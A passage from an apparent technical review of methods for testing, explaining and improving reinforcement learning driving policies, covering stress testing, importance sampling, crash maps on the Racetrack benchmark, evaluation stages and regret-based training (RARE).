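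*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) uses backtracking to create tests before the policy has crashed. A program tries actions in the simulator until it finds a run that completes the task. Whenever it reaches a failure, it returns to the latest state with an untried action. The states it returns to are boundary states, from which one action leads to failure and another may still succeed. The tester then starts the policy at or just before these states and checks whether it avoids failure.

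Tests that start near a crash that can still be avoided are difficult but solvable, so a failure is clearly the policy's fault. The simulator must be able to save and restore a state, which the usual interfaces don't guarantee. Proving that a crash is unavoidable from a given state can also take a long time, since nine actions over five steps already give 59,049 sequences. If accelerations can fail, there is no sharp boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes, because the same action may succeed on one attempt and lead to a crash on the next. The policy may also never reach some of these states on its own.

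### Searching for the most likely crash

The methods described so far choose how a run starts and leave the rest to the simulator. In traffic, much of the danger comes from what other road users do later. Adaptive stress testing lets the search choose these actions while the policy drives. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), using an aircraft collision-avoidance system as their main example.

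A search with full control over other drivers can always produce a crash by having one of them ram the car. Adaptive stress testing discourages this by looking for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a crash:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid s_t)\qquad\text{such that the run ends in a crash}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, such as another driver braking or a sensor error, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability in state $s_t$. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is largest for the most likely sequence. Suppose a policy crashes either after one extreme manoeuvre with probability 0.0001 or after three moderate ones with probability 0.1 each. The sums are −9.2 and −6.9, so the three moderate manoeuvres score higher in the search.

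A reinforcement learning program often does the searching. It receives $\log p$ as its reward at each step, and a large penalty if the run ends without a crash. The penalty grows with the distance by which the cars missed each other, so near misses guide the search.

A search for the most likely crash may not find the most important one. If one type of crash can happen in only one way, with probability 0.001, and another can happen in 50 ways, each with probability 0.0001, the second type is five times as common overall, but the search would still report the first. The search can also report crashes that no policy could have avoided. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mu and colleagues that filters out accidents for which the policy is not responsible.

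### From dangerous tests to a crash rate

A directed search produces far more crashes than ordinary driving would, so the share of tests that end in a crash is not a crash rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws events from a more dangerous distribution $q$ instead of the real one, $p$, and weights each crash by how much more often the tests produced it than real traffic would:

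$$\hat p_{\text{crash}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ crashes}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one of every 1,000 ordinary encounters, and the policy crashes in 20% of those encounters and in no others, so the true crash rate is 0.0002. A tester runs 1,000 encounters and makes the front car brake hard in half of them. About 100 runs crash, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, with a standard error of about 0.00002. Ordinary simulation would need about 555,000 runs to be as precise.

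In longer runs, the weight is a product with one factor for each event whose probability the tester changed. If the tester doubles the probability of 20 events in a row, a run that contains all of them has a weight of about one in a million. A few runs with large weights can then dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, limit this by letting traffic behave normally except at critical moments, so few factors differ from 1. They report measuring crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing does.

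### What the search did not cover

The main objection to falsification is that a list of crashes gives no information about situations the search never tried. Random runs without a crash put an upper bound on the crash probability, but directed runs without a crash don't, because the tests weren't chosen at random and may have missed the situations that cause crashes.

Many developers measure how varied their tests or crashes are. He et al. divided the range of each setting into intervals and counted how many of the resulting cells contained a crash. With 5 intervals per setting, the testing tool CureFuzz found crashes in 10 cells for the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning, and another tool, MDPFuzz, found them in 9. With 100 intervals, the counts were 89 and 30. Only the size of the cells changed, yet the second pair of counts suggests a much wider variety of crashes.

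Chu and colleagues' tool, DiCriTest, uses cells of this kind to steer its search. As long as enough recent tests end in failure, it makes small changes to promising seeds. When the share of failures drops below a threshold, it moves to untested cells, often next to cells with many failures. In 600 tests per CARLA policy, DiCriTest found 183% more failures than MDPFuzz for a policy trained by reinforcement learning and 25% more for one trained by imitation. Its average gain over MDPFuzz was 56% across five policies, but only 24% without the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning.

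DiCriTest's failures for the reinforcement learning policy fell into 42 cells, compared with 9 for MDPFuzz. But by Chu and colleagues' measure of how similar the cars' movements were, DiCriTest's failures were about 4,000 times more alike than MDPFuzz's. They attribute this to different starting situations leading to the same kind of failure. That is plausible, but it would mean the 42 cells do not represent 42 different problems to fix. Random testing covered more cells than DiCriTest on two of the three tasks where Chu and colleagues tried it, though it found fewer failures.

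An even spread of tests does help when there are few settings. With $N$ tests and $M$ settings, PRT tries to keep any two tests out of the same small box, whose sides are a fraction $\tau$ of each setting's range:

$$\tau = N^{-1/M}$$

With 10,000 tests and four settings, $\tau$ is 0.1, so the tests are unlikely to miss a failure region much wider than a tenth of the range in every setting. The parking and DonkeyCar tests of Xu and colleagues have 24 settings. With 10,000 tests, $\tau$ is then 0.68, and reducing it to 0.1 would take $10^{24}$ tests.

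Another response is to combine the search with model checking. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, group the states in recorded runs into a small graph and check it with the model checker Storm. If Storm finds no violation, a search starts from the riskiest recorded states. To identify unfamiliar states, the program compares five networks trained on the same records, whose outputs differ most where data are scarce. If a state is familiar, the program shifts it towards states where the policy's value estimates are inconsistent.

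Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks with obstacles and on insulin dosing. The search found 94 and 86 violations on the navigation tasks, whereas Storm found between 5 and 11 on each of the three tasks. After they added a shield, Storm found none on the navigation tasks, but the search still found 63 and 57. Finding no violations in the graph was therefore no evidence that the policy was safe. The published algorithm records a violation whenever a learned risk score exceeds a threshold, so these numbers are not crash counts. It also alters states during a run, so the policy might never reach some of them on its own.

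Le and colleagues also claim that the combined method misses an existing violation with probability at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a state that the graph marks as high-risk. It also assumes that the five networks recognise unfamiliar states, except with probability $\delta$. These assumptions include most of what a tester would want to prove, and checking them requires already knowing where the failures are.

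Importance sampling is a better answer because it produces a crash rate, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose the policy in the braking example also crashes in one of 2,000 encounters where the front car doesn't brake hard. The true crash rate is then 0.0007. The tester's 1,000 runs include only 500 such encounters, so there is a 78% chance that none of them ends in a crash. In that case, the estimate would still be about 0.0002 and its calculated standard error about 0.00002. If one did end in a crash, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about 0.0022, three times the true rate.

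A tester can guard against this by reserving part of the budget for ordinary random runs. In this example, 3,000 such runs would have an 88% chance of including at least one crash. If none crashed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 0.1%, regardless of which situations the search had covered.

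## Do the findings explain risky routes and manoeuvres?

A crash map shows where a policy fails, and a directed search shows how particular runs end, but neither explains why the policy takes a risky route. An explanation has to identify a cause, meaning a factor that, had it been different, would have led the policy to drive differently. Possible causes include the rewards, the expert that the policy copied, the places where it trained, and chance events during training.

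### The missing route on Ring

The Ring track has two routes to the goal, one along the top and one along the bottom. Gros and colleagues trained one network on it from the starting line and another from random cells, with the car starting at rest in both cases. Their maps of goal probability showed that the first network had learned nothing about the top of the track, while the second network didn't have this gap.

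The map showed the gap, but finding the reason required examining the training. When the car trained from the starting line, its first successful run happened to take the bottom route. The reward raised the network's estimates for the actions leading along that route, so the policy chose them more often and collected further rewards there. Such training also uses fewer random actions over time. *Tracking the Race* (Gros, 2021) used a schedule for similar networks in which the share of random actions falls from 100% to 0.01% in about 9,200 episodes. After that, the car has little chance of finding a second route by accident.

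An engineer could not tell from the learning curves that a route was missing or that random starts would restore it. The car starting from the line first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, and its average return then rose steeply, which would look like a slow start followed by success. The average did not reflect the top of the track because the car had stopped going there. The curve for random starts rose earlier and more steadily, but its final height is not comparable because those episodes begin closer to the goal on average and lose less to discounting.

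Random starts filled the gap, but this is weak evidence for what caused it, because they give the car practice everywhere and would have filled the gap whatever its cause. Gros and colleagues also show only one map for each kind of training. A better test would repeat the training from the starting line with different random seeds and check whether networks that first find the top route go on to ignore the bottom one.

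Lack of practice doesn't always lead to failure. Gros trained a network from the starting line of the Barto-small track, then started the car at rest in a cell in a far corner. The car had passed through that cell only four times in training and had never stood still there, yet it drove to the goal. Networks sometimes apply what they learned in one place to another, and we can't predict when they will from a map of visits alone.

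Random starts can also increase crashes. On a slippery Barto-small track, Gros's network trained from random cells crashed in 10.8% of runs from the starting line, compared with 0.4% for a network trained from the line. But training on the larger Barto-big track needed random starts. The car never reached the goal in 20,000 episodes from the starting line. With random starts, it learned the task in 10,000 episodes, and on a dry track it then reached the goal in every test run from the line.

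### A lost skill on Barto-big

The network described earlier was driving on Barto-big and had trained from random cells. Between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes, its average return rose but its driving near the start of the track got worse. The later version's probability of reaching the goal from there was below 0.25. Yet it had the highest average return of the whole training run, so an engineer choosing by return would have picked it over the earlier one.

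Gros and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the later version probably wasn't accepting more crashes in exchange for a faster line through the first bend. The goal reward is 100 and the probability of reaching the goal from those cells is below 0.25, so the expected return from them is below 25. If the earlier version usually reached the goal from there, no faster line could make up for the loss. The later version was therefore probably driving badly even as measured by its own rewards.

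Interference is a more likely cause. All states share the same weights, so an update that improves the estimates for the last bend can worsen those for the first. Nobody has tested this explanation for Barto-big. An engineer could still use the map by adding practice in the weak area or going back to the earlier version.

### When the risky route pays more

Other risky routes are optimal under the given rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can take a 20-step route with three narrow points, each with a 5% crash risk, or a safe route of 40 steps. Reaching the goal earns 100, a crash carries a penalty of $c$, and the discount factor is 0.99. For simplicity, all crashes happen at step 10, and a reward at step $k$ is multiplied by $0.99^k$. This discounting makes every score 1% lower than it would be under the return formula given earlier, which doesn't affect the comparison.

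The car gets through all three narrow points with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$, so the scores are

$$\text{risky} = 0.857 \times 100 \times 0.99^{20} - 0.143 \times c \times 0.99^{10}, \qquad \text{safe} = 100 \times 0.99^{40}$$

With a crash penalty of 20, the risky route scores about 67.5 and the safe one 66.9, so a policy that maximises return takes the risky route. With a penalty of 50, the risky route scores about 63.7, and the policy takes the safe one. The switch happens at a penalty of about 25, within the range of 20 to 50 that Gros and colleagues used. Two engineers who chose equally reasonable penalties could therefore get policies that take different routes.

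The discount factor has an even stronger effect:

| Discount factor | Risky route, penalty 20 | Risky route, penalty 50 | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 29.0 | 26.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.99 | 67.5 | 63.7 | 66.9 |
| 0.995 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

At 0.95, the safe route is better only if the penalty for crashing exceeds 209, more than twice the reward for reaching the goal. At 0.995, the safe route is better even if there is no penalty for crashing beyond the lost reward.

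A crash map of the risky policy would show a crash probability of about 14% at the fork. A policy that takes the safe route but drives it badly could produce the same 14%. An engineer would need to retrain the policy that drives badly, but retraining the risky one with the same rewards would only make it better at taking the risk.

### What penalties and discounts did in training

Gros tested both settings on real networks, training six networks with different random seeds for each value. Penalties ranged from 0 to 100. On both Barto-small and Ring, successful runs generally took fewer steps as the penalty became milder, as expected from the illustration. Gros concludes that milder penalties produce riskier policies.

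The step counts are only indirect evidence of risk. On Barto-small with random starts, the share of runs that reached the goal barely changed with the penalty, dipping slightly only at penalties of 20 or less. The shorter routes there must have led to few extra crashes. Barto-small is spacious, whereas on the narrow Ring the car is always close to a wall.

Harsh penalties caused a different problem, which the illustration leaves out because it assumes that the policy knows both routes. A car that starts from the line crashes many times before it first finds the goal. If the penalty for each crash is large, the car may learn to avoid walls and never discover the goal. On Barto-small, training from the line went poorly with penalties above 60 on a dry track and above 30 on a slippery one. On Ring, a penalty of 70 gave the most successes with random starts, but training from the line failed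 with it. No single penalty is therefore right for all of Racetrack, let alone for driving.

The discount results also only partly match the illustration. On Barto-small, a factor of 0.95 gave the most successes and 0.8 the fewest steps. A stronger discount should favour short routes, but runs became longer again at 0.5. With that factor, a goal 20 steps away is worth about 0.0002 at the start, which is probably too little for a network to tell a good first action from a bad one.

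With discount factors of 0.999 and 1, some networks learned to reach the goal and then lost the skill. For each cell, Gros plotted the network's highest estimate of the return for a car at rest. These estimates should rise towards the goal, but in a failed network they fell, so they did not guide the car there. Because the policy chooses its actions by comparing these estimates, plotting them comes closer to explaining the failure than a map of goal probability can.

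Gros attributes the faulty estimates to the lack of discounting, which makes a goal reached in ten steps worth as much as one reached in a thousand. The values of all states then drift together until the network can't distinguish them. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every result. In slippery runs from the starting line, a discount factor of 1 did noticeably better than 0.999.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

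The choice of training method also seems to affect risk, but two studies found opposite effects. Gros, Höller and colleagues found that imitating optimal driving on Racetrack produced riskier paths than reinforcement learning. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Hamilton, Musau and colleagues found that F1/10 model racing cars trained by reinforcement learning drove faster and less safely than those trained by imitation.

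Gros reports Racetrack success rates over 10,000 runs per test. From the starting line of a slippery track, the Q-learning policy reached the goal in 99.3% of runs, the policy trained with DAgger in 64.2% and the plain neural imitator in 47.6%. The expert ignores the possibility that accelerations fail, but this can't explain the whole difference. On a dry track with random starts, where accelerations never fail, the Q-learning policy still succeeded in 100% of runs, the DAgger policy in 92.4% and the plain imitator in 57.1%.

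Hamilton and colleagues trained four steering networks of the same size, each reading nine LiDAR distances. Two imitated a path-following program that kept to the middle of the track. One of them learned from a single track, called Porto, and the other from three tracks. The remaining two trained on Porto by reinforcement learning, one with DDPG and one with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour during training. On Porto, at the training speed, none of the four crashed, and the reinforcement learners covered between 14% and 19% more track in the same time by cutting corners. Their margins turned out to be thin when the conditions changed. The table gives the share of 30 simulated runs without a collision:

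| Test | Imitation, one track | Imitation, three tracks | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto, training speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Porto, 1.5 times the speed | 93% | 97% | 0% | 80% |
| Porto with traffic cones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Walker, a track with a junction | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Barca, a track with sharp turns | 83% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The network trained on three tracks had already seen Walker and Barca, so its results there don't test how it drives on unfamiliar tracks. The argument that reinforcement learning is less safe therefore depends on the higher-speed results and the Barca results. With the cones, SAC was the only safe policy. Copying a driver who stays in the middle of an empty track doesn't teach a network to go round an obstacle.

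The training signals in the two studies were nearly opposite. In the Racetrack study, the expert took the shortest route, and the reinforcement learner lost 50 points for a crash. In the F1/10 study, the expert kept away from the walls, and the reinforcement learners earned reward only for progress round the track, so by crashing they lost at most the reward for further progress. In both studies, the riskier policies came from the training signal that gave less weight to keeping clear of the walls. This suggests that risky routes depend more on what the expert or the reward favours than on whether the policy learns by imitation or exploration.

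Neither study can settle the matter, because neither changed its training signal. Doing so would mean training Racetrack imitators on an expert that keeps its distance from the walls, and F1/10 reinforcement learners with a crash penalty. Hamilton and colleagues suggest a related change, a penalty for leaving the middle of the track, but didn't try it.

The reward also doesn't fully explain the cautious driving on Racetrack. The Q-learning target assumes the best possible action at every later step, so on a dry track it favours the shortest route, just as the planner does. Leaving room for failed accelerations benefited the policy only in the training runs on a slippery track. Gros, Höller and colleagues suspect from the action counts that the policy also learned to avoid states in which it might make a fatal choice, but they didn't test this separately.

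### Watching whole runs

A map of goal probability doesn't show which way the car goes. On Ring, a value of 0.9 at the starting line could come from a policy that always takes the top route, always takes the bottom one, or uses both. *TraceVis*, a visualisation tool for DSMC on Racetrack, draws traces, which are complete runs from a chosen start to the goal or a crash, in a three-dimensional view of the track along with the goal and crash probabilities. An engineer can then see whether the runs that crash from one cell take the same line through a bend or crash at scattered points along the track.

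*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, goes further and displays the Q-values, using small symbols that relate them to the directions of the actions, to help experts decide whether to trust a policy. Q-values are useful where a choice is close, because a trace would show only the route the car took. In the route illustration with a penalty of 20, the two routes differ by less than one point in 67, so a small error in the network's estimates could reverse the choice.

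A map by position is much less informative in traffic, because a cell that is safe on an empty road may be dangerous when a car is approaching. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues built a tool for ProcGrid Traffic Gym, which adds other vehicles to Racetrack. A navigation program chooses the streets in that environment, so the tool can explain manoeuvres but not the choice of route.

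The tool rates each moment by the number of steps, $D$, until the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their current velocities. A crash has $D = 0$. Each position on the map has a circle with four rings, one for each value of $D$ from 0 to 3. A ring's colour shows how often moments with that value occurred there. The user can pick a position, list its critical moments, filter them by properties such as speed or the number of vehicles, and open the full run. Arrows show the policy's chosen acceleration, where the car should have gone and where it went.

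Traces can distinguish events that a heat map would count together. In one published example, a random disturbance pushes the car away from its intended cell and into the path of an oncoming vehicle, and the policy then steers clear. If the car had crashed, a heat map would have counted the crash the same way as one where the policy chose to drive into the other lane. But the definition of $D$ covers only other traffic. The tool counts a wall as critical only once the car has hit it, so a habit of driving close to walls produces no warning rings.

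Gros, Groß and colleagues tested the tool on 68 students. Half used it, and the other half saw only the traces, without the overview, the marked critical moments or the arrows. In the first part, the students classified given situations, for example as an avoidable accident or one caused by a random disturbance. The group with the tool did better on all but one question, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find and explain an example of each class. The group with the tool gave about 15% more correct answers and explained 90% of them correctly, and these differences were significant.

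The second result partly reflects the design of the test. The tool marks critical situations, which most of the classes refer to, so its users had less searching to do. The advantage in explanations is harder to attribute to search time, since it counts only examples that the students had already found. Even so, the students were explaining single events, such as a slip on ice followed by a crash. The traces don't record the policy's training, so they can't show why it learned to approach a junction too fast.

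### Testing a heat map as an explanation

Gros and colleagues argue that the maps made both the fault on Ring and its repair obvious. They are right about the fault. A large area of failure next to an area of success is hard to miss, and the learning curve contained no trace of it. The repair was obvious only to someone who also knew where the training runs had started. An engineer who received the finished network from another company would see the same map and have at least four possible causes to choose from:

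| Possible cause of a weak area | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No policy can do better there | The best achievable goal probability is just as low |
| The rewards favour the risk | The risky route has the higher expected return, and a harsher penalty changes the route |
| The car hardly practised there | The training log contains few visits, and practice there removes the weakness |
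| Training overwrote an earlier skill | An older saved version drives the area well |

Only the first check can be done with just the model and the finished network. DSMC can help with the second because it can also estimate how many steps each route takes, but the engineer needs the rewards to turn those estimates into returns. The third and fourth depend on logs and saved versions that usually only the developer has. Several causes can also act together. For example, a policy may avoid a narrow passage because the rewards discourage it, and then drive through it badly for lack of practice.

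A heat map alone describes a policy's failures. It helps explain them when an engineer changes one suspected cause and redraws the map. The penalty and discount experiments come closest to this, because Gros varied one setting at a time over several seeds. The comparison of starting positions on Ring also changed a single setting, but that setting affected both the order in which the car found the routes and how much it practised each.

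An explanation should also allow predictions. If the policy takes the inside line because the penalty for crashing is small, an engineer should be able to predict which way it will go at a fork that isn't on the map. In the user study, students classified and found events that had already happened. A harder test would be to stop a run just before a decision and ask them what the policy will do next.

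## Does more training in weak regions help?

A training program can use a crash map without an engineer to interpret it. At regular intervals, the program pauses training for what researchers call an evaluation stage and measures the current policy in each region. In the next round, the policy gets more practice in the regions where it performed worst. This differs from repairing a finished policy because the policy is still learning.

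The idea of training more in weak regions comes from the Saarland group. Meerkamp (2020) tried it on the Racetrack benchmark in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*. A conference paper followed in 2021, and *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) extended the work to more training algorithms and a second benchmark.

### Two ways to direct the practice

The 2023 version works like this on Racetrack:

1. Train for 10,000 episodes, starting the car at rest in random cells.
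2. Treat each free cell as a region, with the car at rest in that cell as its representative.
3. Use DSMC to estimate how well the policy drives from each cell, as a score $E$ between 0 and 1.
4. Use the scores to direct the next 10,000 episodes, then measure again. There are ten such rounds.

The scores can direct training in two ways. The first is to start more episodes in weak regions. If all regions were equally likely starts before, the new probability of starting in region $i$ is

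$$p_i = \frac{1-E_i+\varepsilon}{\sum_j (1-E_j+\varepsilon)}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.2, keeps the car practising in regions it has mastered, because networks can lose skills they stop practising. If three regions have goal probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, they get 16%, 32% and 53% of the starts. Without the constant, the strongest region would get only 8%.

The second way changes which steps the network learns from and keeps the choice of starts the same. Deep Q-learning stores every step the car takes in a replay buffer and updates the network on random samples from it. The program labels each stored step with the region where its episode began, then samples steps more often if that region is weak. In the example, a step from an episode that began in the weakest region is 3.3 times as likely to be sampled as one from the strongest. Meerkamp first tried ranking steps by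 the cell in which they occurred, but that ranking did not account for the car's speed and often favoured steps that were of little use for learning.

Directed starts work with any reinforcement learning algorithm, while directed replay needs one with a replay buffer.

### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

Meerkamp took one partly trained network per track and continued its training in different ways, ten times each. The table compares starting in random cells with starting more often in weak cells (directed starts). It gives the average probability of reaching the goal for the best network from each run. Meerkamp picked out the hard cells on each map, and the last column gives the share of the gap to the best possible policy that directed starts closed in those cells.

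| Track | All cells, random starts | All cells, directed starts | Hard cells, random starts | Hard cells, directed starts | Hard cells, best possible | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | 95.8% | 95.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 97.1% | 8% |
| Ring | 93.2% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 96.5% | 17% |
| River | 82.0% | 84.7% | 46.1% | 58.1% | 89.2% | 28% |
| Maze | 87.1% | 93.0% | 59.8% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 74% |
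| Narrow alley | 97.4% | 98.6% | 32.9% | 74.1% | 79.8% | 88% |

Half of all accelerations failed on the first three tracks and 10% on the last two. Adding directed replay to directed starts changed the result in the hard cells by at most about 2 points in either direction.

The benefit depends on the shape of the track. On Barto-big, a car starting almost anywhere has to drive through the same bend, so random starts already provide plenty of practice there. The narrow alley is a shortcut only a few cells long, and many runs that start in it end after a single move. With random starts, the replay buffer therefore contains hardly any experience of the alley, and the network keeps losing what it has learned from that experience.

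Directed starts can also make driving slightly worse in easy regions. On Barto-big, the car did worse near the goal because few episodes started there and cars coming from further away drove through too fast to visit every cell.

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports a similar pattern. When the program scored regions by average return, the variation in return between cells fell by up to about 40%, most clearly on Maze. When it scored them by goal probability, the average goal probability rose on Maze and River but not on Barto-big.

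How much the extra training helped also depended on the training algorithm. With dueling deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, evaluation stages hardly changed the average goal probability on Maze but clearly improved it in the hard cells. An actor-critic method, which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them, learned only the area near the goal. Directed starts enlarged that area somewhat, but the policy remained far worse than the Q-learning ones.

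The second benchmark was MiniGrid, in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal, here with six randomly moving obstacles. Training lasted 40,000 episodes with three evaluation stages. With ordinary deep Q-learning, directed replay and directed starts both raised the probability of reaching the goal across the grid, especially from the narrow passages and the cells furthest from the goal. With dueling deep Q-learning, directed replay raised the average probability and directed starts slightly lowered it, but both helped in the hard cells.

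These results come from the best of several training runs, so they don't show what an engineer should expect from a single run. Meerkamp's averages over ten runs are better evidence for that, although the ten runs on each track all started from the same network.

### Goal probability and discounted reward

Evaluation stages can score a region by its average return or by its goal probability, and the two scores can rank regions differently. Suppose the car always reaches the goal from one region, at step 70. From another region, it reaches the goal at step 10 in 70% of runs and crashes at step 10 in the other 30%. With a goal reward of 100, a crash penalty of 50 and a discount factor of 0.99, both regions have an average return of about 50. Scoring by return would therefore give them the same amount of practice, while scoring by goal probability would give the second region more, because it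 is the only one where the car crashes.

It would be simpler to train on goal probability directly, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, no other rewards and no discount. Meerkamp tried this on Barto-small. The policy learned to drive reasonably well, but lost the skill within a few thousand episodes and never recovered it. Gros had seen the same collapse in some networks trained without a discount, whose value estimates became too similar to guide the car. In Meerkamp's experiment, the car drove back and forth. Meerkamp tried forbidding it to return to an earlier state, repeat an action in the same state, or revisit a position except while stopping, but none of these rules solved the problem.

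More oddly, with a discount factor of 0.995, training succeeded when half of all accelerations failed but not when all of them worked. Meerkamp's explanation is that failures make the values of different actions less alike, so the network can tell them apart more easily.

Evaluation stages avoid the collapse by training on discounted rewards and using goal probability only to decide where to train. But the extra training doesn't change the rewards, so it won't stop a policy from taking a risky route that gives a higher reward.

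### Regions where no policy can do well

A policy can score low in a region even when it has nothing left to learn there. From the middle of the narrow alley, the car has to brake successfully five times to get out, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1. The best possible goal probability is therefore $0.9^5$, or about 59%. A policy that achieves this still looks weak, so the cell gets extra practice, while a cell where the policy reaches 90% but could reach 100% gets much less. Meerkamp recognised this problem and would have preferred to use the gap to the optimum, but the optimum is usually unknown.

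Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, estimate this gap instead. Their method is called RARE, and the gap is the regret. In place of the unknown optimum, RARE uses the best score that any earlier evaluation stage measured in or near the state:

$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_{\pi}(s)$$

Here $E_\pi(s)$ is the present policy's score. The following invented example shows the difference from ranking states by weakness alone:

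| State | Best score so far | Present score | Weakness (1 − present score) | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

B gets more practice if the program ranks by weakness, although the policy has never done much better there. Ranking by regret puts A first because an earlier policy drove well from A or somewhere nearby. If the program adds 0.2 to each regret and divides the practice in proportion to the totals, A gets 74% of it.

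Estimated regret is good for finding skills that the network has lost, such as the one near the start of Barto-big, but less reliable for skills it never had. Suppose the optimum at a third state is 0.9, but no policy has yet scored above 0.3 there or nearby. The program gives unmeasured states a best score of 1, so this state gets plenty of practice at first. After the first measurement, its best score drops to 0.3 and its estimated regret to zero. From then on it gets only the minimum practice, even though it has more room for improvement than A.

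### How RARE works

Evaluation stages as described so far require a task in which the car may start almost anywhere. If every run has to begin on the starting line, the program has no other starts to choose from. RARE creates them by saving states that the car visits during training and restoring them later. In the version that directs starts, one round goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting state, either an original one or one from the archive of saved states.
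2. Restore it by setting the simulator to that state. If the simulator can't do this, a separate policy has to drive the car there first.
3. Run an episode from there in the usual way.
4. Save the states on the way that seem worth learning from. One test looks for states where the network's value estimate disagrees with the next reward plus its estimate for the next state. Another looks for unfamiliar states, using the same pair of networks as the fuzzer CureFuzz.
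5. Update the policy from the replay buffer, and repeat these steps for 10,000 episodes.
6. Merge the new states with the old archive and reduce it to a fixed size. The program keeps either one state from each cluster of similar states or a set of states that are as far apart as possible.
7. Measure the policy with DSMC from every archived state and every original start.
8. Estimate the regret at each state and use it to set the starting probabilities for the next round.

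The probability of starting in a state rises with its estimated regret, and a constant of 0.2 ensures that any state can be chosen. To stop the network from forgetting the original task, the program also multiplies the weight of each original start by $1-\psi$ and the weight of each archived state by $\psi$. The value $\psi$ is the policy's average score from the original starts, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. The original starts therefore get more weight while the car drives badly from them, and practice shifts towards the archive as it improves.

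It is unclear how much protection this gives, because the published formula divides by a sum that doesn't match its numerator, so the probabilities don't add up to 1. If the program rescales the weights to add up to 1, two starting cells would get only about 5% of the episodes when the archive holds 150 states with the same regret, even at $\psi = 0.2$.

The other version of RARE uses the same regrets and weights to set how often it replays each experience. It begins half of its episodes at original starts and half at archived states.

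### What RARE achieved

Gros, Müller and colleagues compared RARE with deep Q-learning and with Go-Explore, a method by Ecoffet and colleagues that also restores saved states but gives priority to those visited least often. On the map that illustrates RARE, where the car starts in one of two cells in a corner, deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. Restoring states seems to help even without evaluation stages, and choosing them by regret may help further, although RARE and Go-Explore also differ in other ways.

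In the main experiments, both versions of RARE had higher returns and goal probabilities than the other methods on two of the three tracks, Maze and Hansen-bigger. On River, they did about as well as the others. The difference was larger on a MiniGrid task with a door and moving obstacles, where deep Q-learning never found the goal. Go-Explore did find it, and both versions of RARE did better than Go-Explore.

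These averages leave out training runs that never reached the goal. Suppose one method fails in half its runs and has a goal probability of 0.8 in the others, while a second has 0.7 every time. The published averages would be 0.8 and 0.7, but an engineer who trains once can expect only 0.4 from the first method. The averages therefore understate RARE's advantage if deep Q-learning failed more often, and overstate it if RARE did. A fair comparison also needs the share of failed runs for each method.

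Gros and colleagues designed another map, Maze-extended, to separate the effects of restoration and regret. It has a narrow alley where even the best policy often crashes. Go-Explore found no solution in the alley. A version of RARE that ranked states by weakness learned to drive there, but it kept practising after there was little left to gain. The full method practised there less. In the version that directs where episodes start, adding regret also significantly raised both return and the probability of reaching the goal.

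This supports the argument for regret in the situation it was meant for. But the team built the map to demonstrate the effect, and the experiment doesn't show how much regret contributed on Maze or Hansen-bigger, where fewer regions may have such a low limit on achievable performance.

### The price of measuring

These studies gave every method the same number of training episodes, but didn't count the runs used to measure the policy. On Maze, Meerkamp measured the policy from 606 cells after every 1,000 episodes, with 738 runs per cell. Each measurement took about 230 seconds on a 12-core machine, while the 1,000 training episodes took about 40 seconds. Ordinary training could have completed nearly seven times as many episodes in the combined time. More random starts might not have helped in the narrow alley, where the network kept forgetting, but none of the studies compared methods given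 equal time.

RARE needs fewer measurements because its archive on Maze holds 151 states, a quarter of the number of free cells, and it measures them only every 10,000 episodes. Even so, at the error of 0.05 that RARE allows during training, a fixed number of runs per state would mean about 111,000 runs per evaluation stage, more than the 100,000 episodes in the whole training. Stopping early when the result is clear would reduce the number, and measurement runs take less computation than training episodes because the network doesn't learn from them.

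On Racetrack, 111,000 runs are acceptable. In a detailed driving simulator where a run takes ten seconds, they would take about 13 days on one machine. Since the program only needs a rough ranking of states, an engineer could accept an error of 0.1 instead of 0.05, which would cut the number of runs to a quarter.

Dividing the map by position also works less well when other vehicles or obstacles move. The MiniGrid experiments averaged over random obstacle positions, which can hide a dangerous arrangement.

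### Continuous steering and speed

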